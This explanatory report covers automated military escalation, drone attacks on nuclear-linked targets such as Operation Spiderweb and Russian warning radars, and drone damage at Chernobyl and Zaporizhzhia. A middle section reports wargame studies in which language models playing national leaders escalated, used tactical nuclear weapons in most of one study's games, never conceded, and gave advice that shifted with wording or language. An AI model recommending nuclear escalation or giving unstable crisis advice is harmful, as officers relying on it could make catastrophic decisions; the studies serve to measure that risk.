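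Warnings from the other side could also give a country more time to respond. If Belarus did pass on information about stray drones in September 2025, as it says, even a few minutes' notice would have helped Polish pilots. But after Tusk's warning about staged accidents, a message from Belarus that a drone had strayed off course might make Poland more suspicious.

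## How automated systems could escalate against each other before people intervene

When stray drones entered Lithuania and Poland, people decided whether to fire, even if they had only minutes. If two opposing armies both let software return fire without human approval, one mistaken shot could set off a series of automatic replies, and the fighting could grow much larger before any officer understood how it had begun. Writers on military AI call this a flash war.

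### The argument and the stock market crash behind it

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a severe political crisis in which two sides have moved swarms of autonomous drones close to each other. At that range, a swarm that waited for a human decision might not survive an attack, so both sides have programmed their swarms to evade or counter-attack within a split second. One swarm fires because its software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or because a drone on the other side malfunctions and swerves. The other swarm then detects a real attack and fires back. Neither side could have tested beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software.

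The term "flash war" comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, used it as the title of one part of his book *Army of None* (2018). On the afternoon of the crash, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. One investor's program was selling futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the market, at a rate tied to the previous minute's trading volume. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The contracts' price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in them for five seconds.

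Altmann and Sauer also cite a slower case from 2011, in which two booksellers' programs pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million, although neither program had malfunctioned. One always set its price just below its rival's, and the other charged about 27 per cent more than the first, so the price rose by more than a quarter in each round until one of the sellers stepped in.

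A stock exchange has the authority to halt all its traders at once, but nobody has that authority over two armies. Altmann and Sauer fear that autonomous weapons would also remove a safeguard that worked in the Cold War, which was the time to check whether an attack was real. American and Soviet warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds. Officers had 10 to 30 minutes before the supposed missiles would land, and they used it to check the warnings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the argument to whole national defence systems. It points out that the market recovered quickly in 2010, whereas the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic.

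### How fast an exchange could grow

A simple model shows why the delay matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose each exchange multiplies the amount of fire by *g*, and people manage to stop the fighting after *n* exchanges. If the first response was *R*₀, the last one is:

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ × *g*ⁿ

If an exchange takes 10 seconds and people need five minutes to notice the fighting, understand it and stop it, 30 exchanges happen before they intervene (*n* = 30). If each response is a fifth larger than the one before (*g* = 1.2), the response after 30 exchanges is about 237 times the original. If each is a tenth smaller (*g* = 0.9), it shrinks to about 4 per cent of the original.

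| Growth per exchange (*g*) | Response after 1 minute (6 exchanges) | Response after 5 minutes (30 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% of the first | 4% of the first |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1.8 times the first | 17 times the first |
| 1.2 | 3 times the first | 237 times the first |

A small change in the rules or the sensors can move *g* above or below 1. Suppose each side's software fires two shots for every incoming shot it detects. If it detects 60 per cent of them, *g* is 1.2 and the exchange grows, but at 45 per cent *g* is 0.9 and the exchange dies out. Better sensors would therefore make the loop more dangerous once it was running, although they would also prevent some of the false alarms that could start it.

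Growth on this scale uses up weapons quickly. If the first response is a single missile and *g* is 1.2, the two sides together will have fired about 1,400 missiles by the end of the five minutes. If they had only 200 ready between them, they would run out after a little more than three minutes. The model also assumes that *g* stays constant. In a real exchange, it might fall as each side destroyed the other's launchers, or jump if a shot hit something that the software was programmed to defend with a larger response.

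### What would have to be true, and what is true now

Automated systems can escalate against each other before people intervene only if both sides have given their systems the authority to fire, the systems are in contact, each has ammunition ready, and no automatic limit stops the exchange first.

Today's drones mostly can't respond to an attack without a human decision, because people still launch them. Even Russia's V2U, which reportedly picks its own targets, flies only after a crew has sent it. Patriot and similar air defences can fire by themselves, but Altmann and Sauer describe such defences as automatic rather than autonomous, because they stay in fixed positions or on ships and trailers and fire at incoming objects within narrow settings. When Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the mistakes didn't escalate, because nothing on the receiving end fired back automatically.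 Some advanced defences do shoot at the source of incoming fire, which automated systems would need to do to keep attacking each other without human decisions.

How quickly two sides can strike each other depends on the speed of their weapons and the distance between them. At 100 km/h a drone covers less than 300 metres in 10 seconds, so two swarms could keep up the pace in the example only if they were within a few hundred metres of each other. An FPV drone takes three minutes to cross 5 km, and a Shahed-type drone launched from 50 km away takes 16. If each side replied only after a drone had hit it, five minutes would allow one or two exchanges with the FPV drones and none with the Shahed-type drones. Missiles would shorten the cycle because they are much faster, and software that replied as soon as it detected a launch would shorten it with any weapon.

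Ammunition is plentiful in Ukraine, but crews prepare and launch their drones from many separate positions. An escalation loop between automated systems could use only weapons that were already armed and connected to the software.

Outsiders can't check what automatic limits the two armies' software contains, but a limit on either side is enough to stop the exchange. If one army's launchers stop after ten shots until an officer releases them, the other army's software soon has no new shots to respond to. An army might still leave out the limit because it fears that an enemy without one would win in the first few minutes.

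Jamming already meets more of these conditions than shooting does. Some Ukrainian detection systems can trigger a jammer immediately, radio signals cross the front almost instantly, and a jammer needs no ammunition. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only "in things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. If two armies' jammers kept triggering each other, they would soon reach full power and could escalate no further. This would kill nobody directly, but it could leave both armies without communications during a crisis.

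As far as is publicly known, no two opposing drone forces meet all four conditions, mainly because they lack automatic launch. If two opposing armies linked their detectors to loaded launchers, as some Ukrainian brigades have linked theirs to jammers, they would be much closer to a flash war.

Armies have their own reason not to delegate firing decisions to software, since software that fires at machine speed can destroy friendly forces just as quickly. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge this risk and limit their claim to opponents who both have autonomous weapons. But Work conceded that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival proved more willing to delegate.

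Even a runaway exchange might fall far short of catastrophe. A final response of 237 drones would be only slightly larger than an average night of Russian long-range attacks on Ukraine in November 2026. But the same exchange between two states at peace could start a war. Most of the danger lies in how leaders would decide to answer the deaths, with little idea of who had fired first.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a far larger version, in which AI systems control fleets of tens of millions of drones. Leaders write red lines into the software and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. One violation triggers a counterattack that crosses a more serious red line, and the exchange escalates into a war that kills almost everyone. They present this as an outcome to avoid, and the story is not evidence that it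 will happen. The most believable part is that leaders might set *g* above 1 on purpose, because promising to hit back harder looks strong, and then find it difficult to lower without looking weak.

### A wargame with machines on every side

Yuna Huh Wong led a RAND study of the problem, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which used a game with human players. In the scenario, China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. They had speculated that robots might destroy only one another, and that nobody would care or even notice.

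The machines in the game went on to escalate in ways that people had not expected and could not manage, and the fighting eventually killed people in the scenario. Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and changed the rest of the game. This fits the experiments on lost drones, in which people held back as long as nobody had died.

To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. A side that does this by giving its machines more autonomy removes human checks just when a mistake would do the most damage. The study suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, though an ally may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment. It also predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate.

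Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, describes in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) how such a signal could fail. A commander reduces the number of attacks to show restraint or make room for talks. The enemy's software, written to exploit every tactical opportunity, treats the lull as a weakness and attacks harder. In the feedback model, the commander has tried to bring *g* below 1, and the enemy's software has pushed it back up.

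The wargame is thin evidence. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends playing out more scenarios. The weapons were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on assumptions. The game shows that players can lose control of automated forces under those assumptions, but not how often this would happen with real forces.

### Fear of a fast attack

Speed could also cause escalation even when people still make every decision. Laird argues that a government facing weapons that can strike at machine speed may attack first, because it expects to be too weak to respond after being hit. He also warns that if fighting moves faster than political decisions, leaders lose time to exchange messages and look for a way out. Commanders want to act faster than the enemy can respond, but a nuclear-armed enemy that can't keep up may do something desperate.

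*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green, likewise warns that fear of losing quickly could push a government to escalate. But it adds that autonomous systems might sometimes buy leaders time, and that automation could make military communications harder to disrupt. A government that can still reach its forces has less reason to rush.

For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers ran crisis games in early 2023 with officials and analysts who had at least ten years' experience in national security. They randomly varied what the players knew about a rival great power's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on strategy. The games tested reactions to a rival's general use of AI rather than to armed swarms a few hundred metres from the players' own forces, so Laird could still be right about a crisis of that kind. But the result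 suggests that leaders won't panic merely because an enemy has adopted AI. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) also sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI could transform deterrence.

### Language models in the role of leaders

Human wargames are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun using large language models to play the leaders, which lets them run the same crisis many times. Much of this work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an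 invasion or a cyber attack, and the researchers ran each one ten times.

All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained using people's scores of its answers, escalated most. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which better reasoning did not remove the problem.

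In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users without technical skill could reduce escalation. They repeated the neutral version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran it ten times for each change. The average escalation score without changes was 6.37. It fell by 48 per cent when they removed almost all randomness from the model's output, and by 57 per cent when they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

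The de-escalation instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. It also eliminated nuclear actions, which the unmodified model had chosen an average of 0.08 times per country in each game. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so part of the improvement may be passivity. If an instruction this short can halve escalation, a different one might also double it.

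*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more capable models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns. In each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and each announced an intention that could differ from what it did. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Similarly, a commander whose drones fired by mistake would know it was an accident, but the other side would not.

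*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of Payne's games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model made concessions or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence. GPT-5.2 became far more willing to use nuclear weapons when a game had a deadline. It won six of its eight games with a deadline against the other models, but none of its four open-ended games.

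The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gives much lower figures. It put 151 scenarios written by experts to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation most often.

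The two studies' figures conflict less than they seem to, because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne's 95 per cent is the share of games in which a model used a tactical nuclear weapon at any point. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 45 per cent of games would include it. At 10 per cent per choice, 96 per cent would. A model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike could therefore still be dangerous if people consulted it throughout a long crisis.

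### How much the wording matters

The models' answers are also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike made three models choose them more often. It may be reasonable for a model's advice to vary by country, but it shouldn't change when the same question is repeated.

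*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found even larger shifts. Nine models advised a country in a board game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. In one version the country was already certain to win, so the strike gained nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched it in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent told the model to write all its reasoning in English, and was 37 per cent when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in either language. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians, so these rates describe an extreme case.

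League and Dawson could not reproduce the escalation at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and twice found a way out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that the goals a game sets cause the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, attribute it to training texts full of coercion and nuclear strategy. League and Dawson can't say which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They propose running a single model a few hundred times to find out.

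These rates are not evidence about *g* in an exchange between swarms, because language models are too slow to fly a drone in combat, and the air defences that can fire by themselves follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. The rates also don't predict what real commanders would do, because a commander has to answer for any deaths and can ask for more time or reject every option on the list.

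The simulations are more relevant to the advice that commanders receive. American staff already use Claude in Maven, and an officer with five minutes to stop an exchange might ask such a system what is happening and what to do. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some officers would follow a bad answer. An officer could ask again in different words to see whether the answer changes, but there may not be time.

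## How drones and disruption can reach nuclear forces

A language model in a simulated crisis can pick a nuclear strike from a menu, but a real government would need a much stronger reason to launch one, such as fear that an enemy is about to destroy its nuclear weapons. Ukrainian drones have destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons and damaged a Russian radar built to detect a nuclear attack. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, but specialists had worried for years about attacks on targets like these.

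### Entanglement

Nuclear and conventional forces often share bases, sensors and communications. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several forms of this overlap. Russia keeps bombers that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons at the same bases as other aircraft. Some American and Russian ports host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons. American early-warning radars and satellites detect nuclear missiles and also help to intercept conventional ones.

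An army fighting a conventional war has good reasons to attack enemy command and warning systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes on these systems that are meant only to hamper the enemy's conventional operations but also weaken its control of its nuclear weapons. The United States saved money after the Cold War by keeping fewer backups in its nuclear command system, so each loss would matter more.

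Losing its radars can greatly reduce a state's ability to retaliate. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear missiles and expects an enemy's first strike to destroy 90 per cent of them. If its radars detect the attack in time, it can launch all 300 before the enemy's warheads land. Without the radars, it can count on only 30. A government that has lost its radars may therefore feel almost as threatened as one that has lost most of its missiles.

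A government that fears an attack on its nuclear forces might disperse its mobile missiles, put its bombers on alert or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The other side may mistake these protective measures for preparations to strike first, a danger that Acton, Li and Zhao call crisis instability. If the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites, for example, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so that it could fire them quickly if its radars failed too. In an extreme case, it might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

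The United States has less reason to fear losing its whole arsenal, but it could still mistake an attack on its warning satellites for the start of a nuclear attack. It would also need many of the same sensors to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear missiles if the war later turned nuclear. American leaders who were losing those sensors might decide to act while they still could. In 2018 the United States warned that it might respond with nuclear weapons to attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems.

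Hacking shared communications carries an extra risk, because the victim may mistake spying software for a weapon. Technicians who find foreign code in a network that carries nuclear orders may not be able to tell whether it was meant to read the messages or block them. Cheap AI hacking tools could make such discoveries more common.

Acton and colleagues acknowledge that few people in China or Russia consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk. They argue that this makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who don't expect misunderstandings take fewer precautions in peacetime and are quicker to assume the worst in war. The Ukrainian attacks are a partial test of these fears.

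### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched by remote control from cargo trucks inside Russia. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports that the SBU had spent a year and a half preparing the operation and named four targets: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the far north, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo. According to Janes, the drones were short-range first-person-view (FPV) models, so the trucks had to bring them close to their targets.

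Ukraine at first claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) reports a senior NATO official's estimate that the drones damaged 40 aircraft, including those destroyed. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found satellite evidence for 15 destroyed aircraft and drone footage of up to 23 hits. Liang gives a lower count of seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one An-12 transport.

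| Who counted | Destroyed | Hit or damaged, including destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | no separate figure | 41 |
| NATO official | 10–13 | 40 |
| American officials | about 10 | no figure |
| The Insider | 15 | up to 23 |
| Liang | 12 | no figure |

The lower counts of destroyed aircraft have the best support. Janes' radar imagery of Olenya shows four wrecked Tu-95MS bombers and the An-12. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* cites an analyst who identified three more destroyed Tu-95MS bombers and up to four Tu-22M3s that were destroyed or badly damaged. These add up to Liang's total. The number of damaged aircraft is much less certain, because a small warhead can leave a hole that doesn't show in satellite images.

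Onboard AI seems to have been a backup for the pilots. In a statement relayed by TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*, the SBU said it had combined AI algorithms with manual control. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that the software took over when drones lost their signal. The SBU also said that each warhead detonated when it reached a "specifically designated target". If so, people had chosen the targets and the software guided the drones on their final approach. TWZ could not confirm the account, but it is plausible because a large bomber parked in the open is one of the easiest things for recognition software to find.

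The bombers are a clear case of entanglement. The Tu-95MS can carry nuclear weapons, and the US-Russian New START treaty counted it as a strategic bomber. Russia also uses it to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine. The NATO official said the destroyed aircraft had launched more than 3,000 of them. Janes described footage of a drone flying under a bomber that carried a Kh-101, the type of missile that later landed in Poland. Ukraine therefore had a conventional reason to attack the bombers that was obvious to the Russian government.

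Russia called the attacks terrorism, confirmed some damage and made arrests. According to Tochnyi, an open-source research group, Russia then cleared the wreckage and moved in replacement aircraft. It kept bombing Ukraine with conventional weapons. Its restraint with nuclear weapons is easy to explain, because the attack did not come close to disarming it. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers in service, so it lost about 13 per cent of them. The attack did not touch its land-based missiles or submarines.

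The same attack during a crisis with the United States could have been more dangerous. Russia would have had good reason to spread its remaining bombers across more airfields or keep some in the air. Acton (2020) warns in *Is It a Nuke?* that nuclear weapons are becoming harder to tell from conventional ones before launch. American officers watching armed bombers take off might not have known whether the weapons on board were nuclear. The day after the operation, the chief of staff of the US Air Force wondered aloud what the United States would do if it were attacked in the same way.

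### The strikes on Russia's warning radars

A year before Spiderweb, Ukrainian drones had attacked two radar sites used to detect nuclear missiles. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that the attack of 22 May 2024 damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. A later attack targeted a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-controlled territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire around that site but no damage to the radar.

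A Ukrainian official said the radars tracked drones and missiles. Geometry makes this doubtful for drones, because the curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects. A radar's approximate range in kilometres is:

*d* = 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

Here *h*₁ is the height of the radar and *h*₂ the height of the target, both in metres. A radar 30 metres above the ground can detect a drone at 100 metres from only about 63 km away. If it is powerful enough and points in the right direction, it can detect a ballistic missile at 50 km altitude from about 940 km away. Armavir is hundreds of kilometres from the front, so its radar could help detect missiles but could hardly ever detect drones.

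Acton calculated that the Armavir radar covered only a narrow part of the war zone, including Crimea. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024), he suggests that Ukraine may have attacked the radar to protect the American ATACMS ballistic missiles it was about to fire at Crimea. But those missiles were already getting through, so the benefit was probably modest. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan and was too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine. An American official said neither site had supported Russia's war.

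Russia had other warning sensors, so the damage probably did little to weaken its defences. Acton was more worried that Russia would expect further attacks, or believe that Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the strikes with a nuclear attack, so they were dangerous only to the extent that Russian leaders thought the United States might exploit the gap in radar coverage. Senator Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, publicly speculated that the Americans had known about the strikes or even directed them.

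The American government told Ukraine it was concerned. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response". Acton thought Russia was unlikely to use nuclear weapons because doing so would be so disproportionate, but that it might make more threats or raise the alert level of its nuclear forces. He also argued that even if Russia did not escalate, this would not show that the risk had been acceptable, since even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war matters.

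Acton wanted the United States to keep its limits on how Ukraine used American weapons. Those limits did not cover the radar attacks, which Ukraine carried out with its own drones. A nuclear-armed ally can refuse to supply a missile or the data to aim it, but it has less control over a partner that builds its own long-range weapons cheaply. Because Ukraine was fighting for survival, it had more reason than the United States to accept a slightly higher risk of nuclear war.

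An attack on radars is more alarming when the attacker has nuclear weapons. When Iran attacked American and allied radars in 2026, American leaders had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow, because Iran was not known to have nuclear weapons. If Chinese drones destroyed the same radars, those leaders would have to consider that a nuclear strike might follow.

### Russia's doctrine and the nightly raids

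In 2024, Russia's nuclear doctrine already allowed nuclear use in response to conventional attacks on its nuclear command system. Acton thought the radar strikes met that condition, but that the threat should be taken "seriously rather than literally". That November, Russia revised the doctrine to include a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border among the situations in which it allows nuclear use.

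Ukraine has since sent very large numbers of drones across that border. The Russian defence ministry's highest claim, 1,441 drones shot down in one night, is unreliable, but even a tenth of that would be 144. These raids are mass launches in any ordinary sense, and Russia has responded to them with conventional weapons.

A doctrine allows leaders to consider nuclear use but does not oblige them to order it. The most likely explanation for Russia's conduct is that the clause is mainly a warning to NATO. Nuclear use against Ukraine would do Russia enormous harm and would not stop the drones, because Ukraine builds and launches them at many separate sites.

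This record is fairly reassuring about Ukrainian raids like the current ones. It is weaker evidence of how Russia would react if several hundred drones and aircraft crossed the border from a NATO country. Those could be the first wave of an attack by a nuclear-armed alliance, and Russian commanders would have to judge whether they were while the drones were still in the air. Russia's restraint also makes its real threshold harder to identify. If a government repeatedly lets others cross a line it has announced, they may stop believing its warnings and cross a line it is prepared to enforce.

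### Searching for mobile missiles

Bombers and radars stay in places that an attacker can find in satellite images. States put part of their nuclear forces on trucks and submarines because these can move and hide. Whether drones could still destroy them depends largely on how much area the drones would have to search.

Suppose a missile launcher is hiding somewhere in 10,000 square kilometres of forest, 1,500 km from the border. A Shahed-type drone with the longest estimated range, 2,500 km, could fly there and search for another 1,000 km. If its camera can recognise a launcher within a strip 1 km wide, it covers 1,000 square kilometres before it runs out of fuel. Trees and nets hide the launcher well, so assume that the software recognises it only 30 per cent of the time when the drone flies over. If the drones search at random, the chance that at least one finds the launcher is:

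*P* = 1 − e^(−*npa*/*A*)

Here *n* is the number of drones, *p* the chance of recognition, *a* the area each drone covers and *A* the total area. With these values, 77 drones have a 90 per cent chance of finding the launcher and, at $35,000 each, would cost about $2.7 million. This is the best argument for taking the threat seriously, because a search that once required expensive aircraft and crews willing to fly over enemy territory becomes affordable, even if the attacker loses every drone.

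However, at 185 km/h the drones need about eight hours to reach the forest. If Russia detected them at the border and the launcher drove off at 40 km/h, it could be more than 300 km away when the drones arrived. The area to search would grow to over 300,000 square kilometres, and the attacker would need about 2,500 drones for the same chance. Roads would narrow the search, because a heavy launcher can't drive anywhere it likes. But if air defences stopped four drones out of five, the attacker would need five times as many.

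A disarming attack also has to find nearly every launcher. If there were 20 launchers and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 would be 12 per cent. The attacker would miss two on average, and the state under attack could probably still retaliate with those. Dummy launchers would attract some of the drones, and tunnels would hide real launchers from cameras. A drone that found its target would still have to do enough damage to prevent a launch.

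Such a search would also require more autonomy than either army in Ukraine normally uses. To steer a drone 1,500 km inside enemy territory, a pilot would need a satellite link or a long chain of relays. Without either, the software would have to choose the target itself, and a mistake could be serious in a war that the attacker meant to keep conventional. Acton, Li and Zhao warn that American forces could hit Chinese nuclear missiles by accident because some look much like conventional ones. A drone's small computer would have the same difficulty telling them apart, and less information to work with.

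Drones are a greater threat to launchers still at their bases. Short-range drones hidden nearby, as in Operation Spiderweb, would cut the warning time from hours to minutes, and the attacker would already know which buildings to watch. A government can reduce this danger by moving its launchers into the countryside early in a crisis. But the other side may mistake this step for preparation to attack, so fear of drones could start the sequence that Acton and colleagues describe even if nobody launches a drone.

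### Searching for submarines

A submarine at sea is harder to find. Radio waves and light travel only a short distance through seawater, so a flying drone with a camera or radar will normally miss a submerged submarine. Searchers mostly have to listen for it, using ships, aircraft that drop sound sensors, or underwater drones.

Suppose a submarine patrols an area of 1 million square kilometres, and underwater drones search for it at 6 km/h. If each drone can hear the submarine up to 2 km away on either side, it searches 24 square kilometres an hour, or 576 a day. A hundred drones would need about 17 days to cover the area once. A submarine moving at 10 km/h could travel more than 4,000 km in that time, so it could easily enter water the drones had already searched.

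The result depends heavily on these invented numbers. A thousand drones would finish in under two days, and sensors with twice the range would halve that time. An attacker could instead wait outside a port and try to follow each submarine as it left. But a fast submarine can outrun a small battery-powered drone, and the drone has to surface to send a long-range radio message. Large fleets of underwater drones might eventually make patrols riskier, especially in narrow seas, but losing track of even one submarine could leave the attacker open to devastating retaliation.

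Searching for missile submarines could cause a crisis before any were found. Acton and colleagues note that a state may be unable to tell whether an enemy is hunting its attack submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles. They expect navies to use uncrewed underwater vehicles more aggressively, because no lives are at risk. A commander might send them into waters too dangerous for a crewed submarine, and the other side might see this as a threat to its last means of retaliation.

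A submarine in port is much easier to attack than one at sea, and unidentified drones have flown over France's Île Longue submarine base. Small drones could damage equipment on a submarine's deck, or the cranes and power supplies around it, and keep it from sailing. States that keep some submarines at sea at all times could still retaliate.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the defender has the advantage in protecting dispersed missiles and submarines at sea, while the attacker has the advantage against anything parked in a known place. But a state with few submarines and little confidence in its air defences could come to believe that drones threaten its ability to retaliate long before they do, and act on that belief.

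### Radiation from damaged power plants

Drones have also hit nuclear power plants. A damaged reactor cannot explode like a nuclear weapon, but it can release radiation if its fuel overheats. Just after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of the heat it produced at full power, and about half a per cent after a day. Pumps have to carry this heat away. If a plant loses outside power, the pumps depend on diesel generators, so an attack on a power line can be more dangerous than a hit on the reactor's thick concrete walls.

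The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has staff at Ukraine's nuclear sites. At 1.50 a.m. on 14 February 2025, its team at Chernobyl heard an explosion. According to the IAEA's *Update 275* (2025), a drone had struck the huge steel arch covering the reactor destroyed in 1986. Inspectors examined the arch the next day and found a hole about six metres wide through both layers of cladding, though the main beams seemed sound and radiation stayed normal (*Update 276*, 2025).

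The damage was worse than it appeared from the radiation readings. The IAEA's *Update 331* of December 2025 reported that a later mission had confirmed the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material. Further temporary repairs were planned for 2026, but full restoration has to wait until the war ends. Until then, if the old structure inside collapses, it could release dust that the arch was supposed to contain.

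On 7 June 2026 a drone damaged a building at a storage site for used reactor fuel near Chernobyl, a few hundred metres from casks of fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026) reports that radiation levels stayed normal.

The Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, near the front line, has the most persistent problem. It had lost all outside power 12 times by 13 December 2025, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) puts the total at 28 by late November 2026. The plant lost outside power about five times as often in the past year as earlier in the war. Drones did not cause all of these failures. The reports usually attribute them to "military activity", which also includes shelling and missile attacks on the wider grid.

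In the latest failure, on 25 November, four emergency generators started automatically. Staff later switched off two to save diesel, turned off the heating and stopped the pumps that cool the reactors. Temperatures rose slowly but stayed within normal limits, and the plant had diesel for more than ten days. Staff could stop the pumps because the reactors had not produced electricity since 2022 and their nuclear fuel had cooled considerably. They would have had much less time if a reactor had been running the day before.

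The generators protect well against a short power cut, but repairs can be slow because workers need a local ceasefire to reach the lines. The IAEA was trying to arrange its ninth such ceasefire. During an earlier one, on 5 June, a drone injured Russian soldiers who were clearing mines so that engineers could repair the main line. At the end of June, in the nearby city, drones also badly damaged a fire station that supports the plant's own brigade, according to Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026).

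Attacks on staff also weaken the Zaporizhzhia plant, which needs experienced people to start generators and ration fuel and can't replace them quickly. Its Russian management blamed Ukrainian drones for an employee's death in November and called it the 15th since April (The Straits Times, *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant worker killed in drone strike, Russian management says*, 2026). The IAEA's record includes three deaths between 29 October and 10 November, one of them only alleged by Russian officials (Katola, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, 2026).

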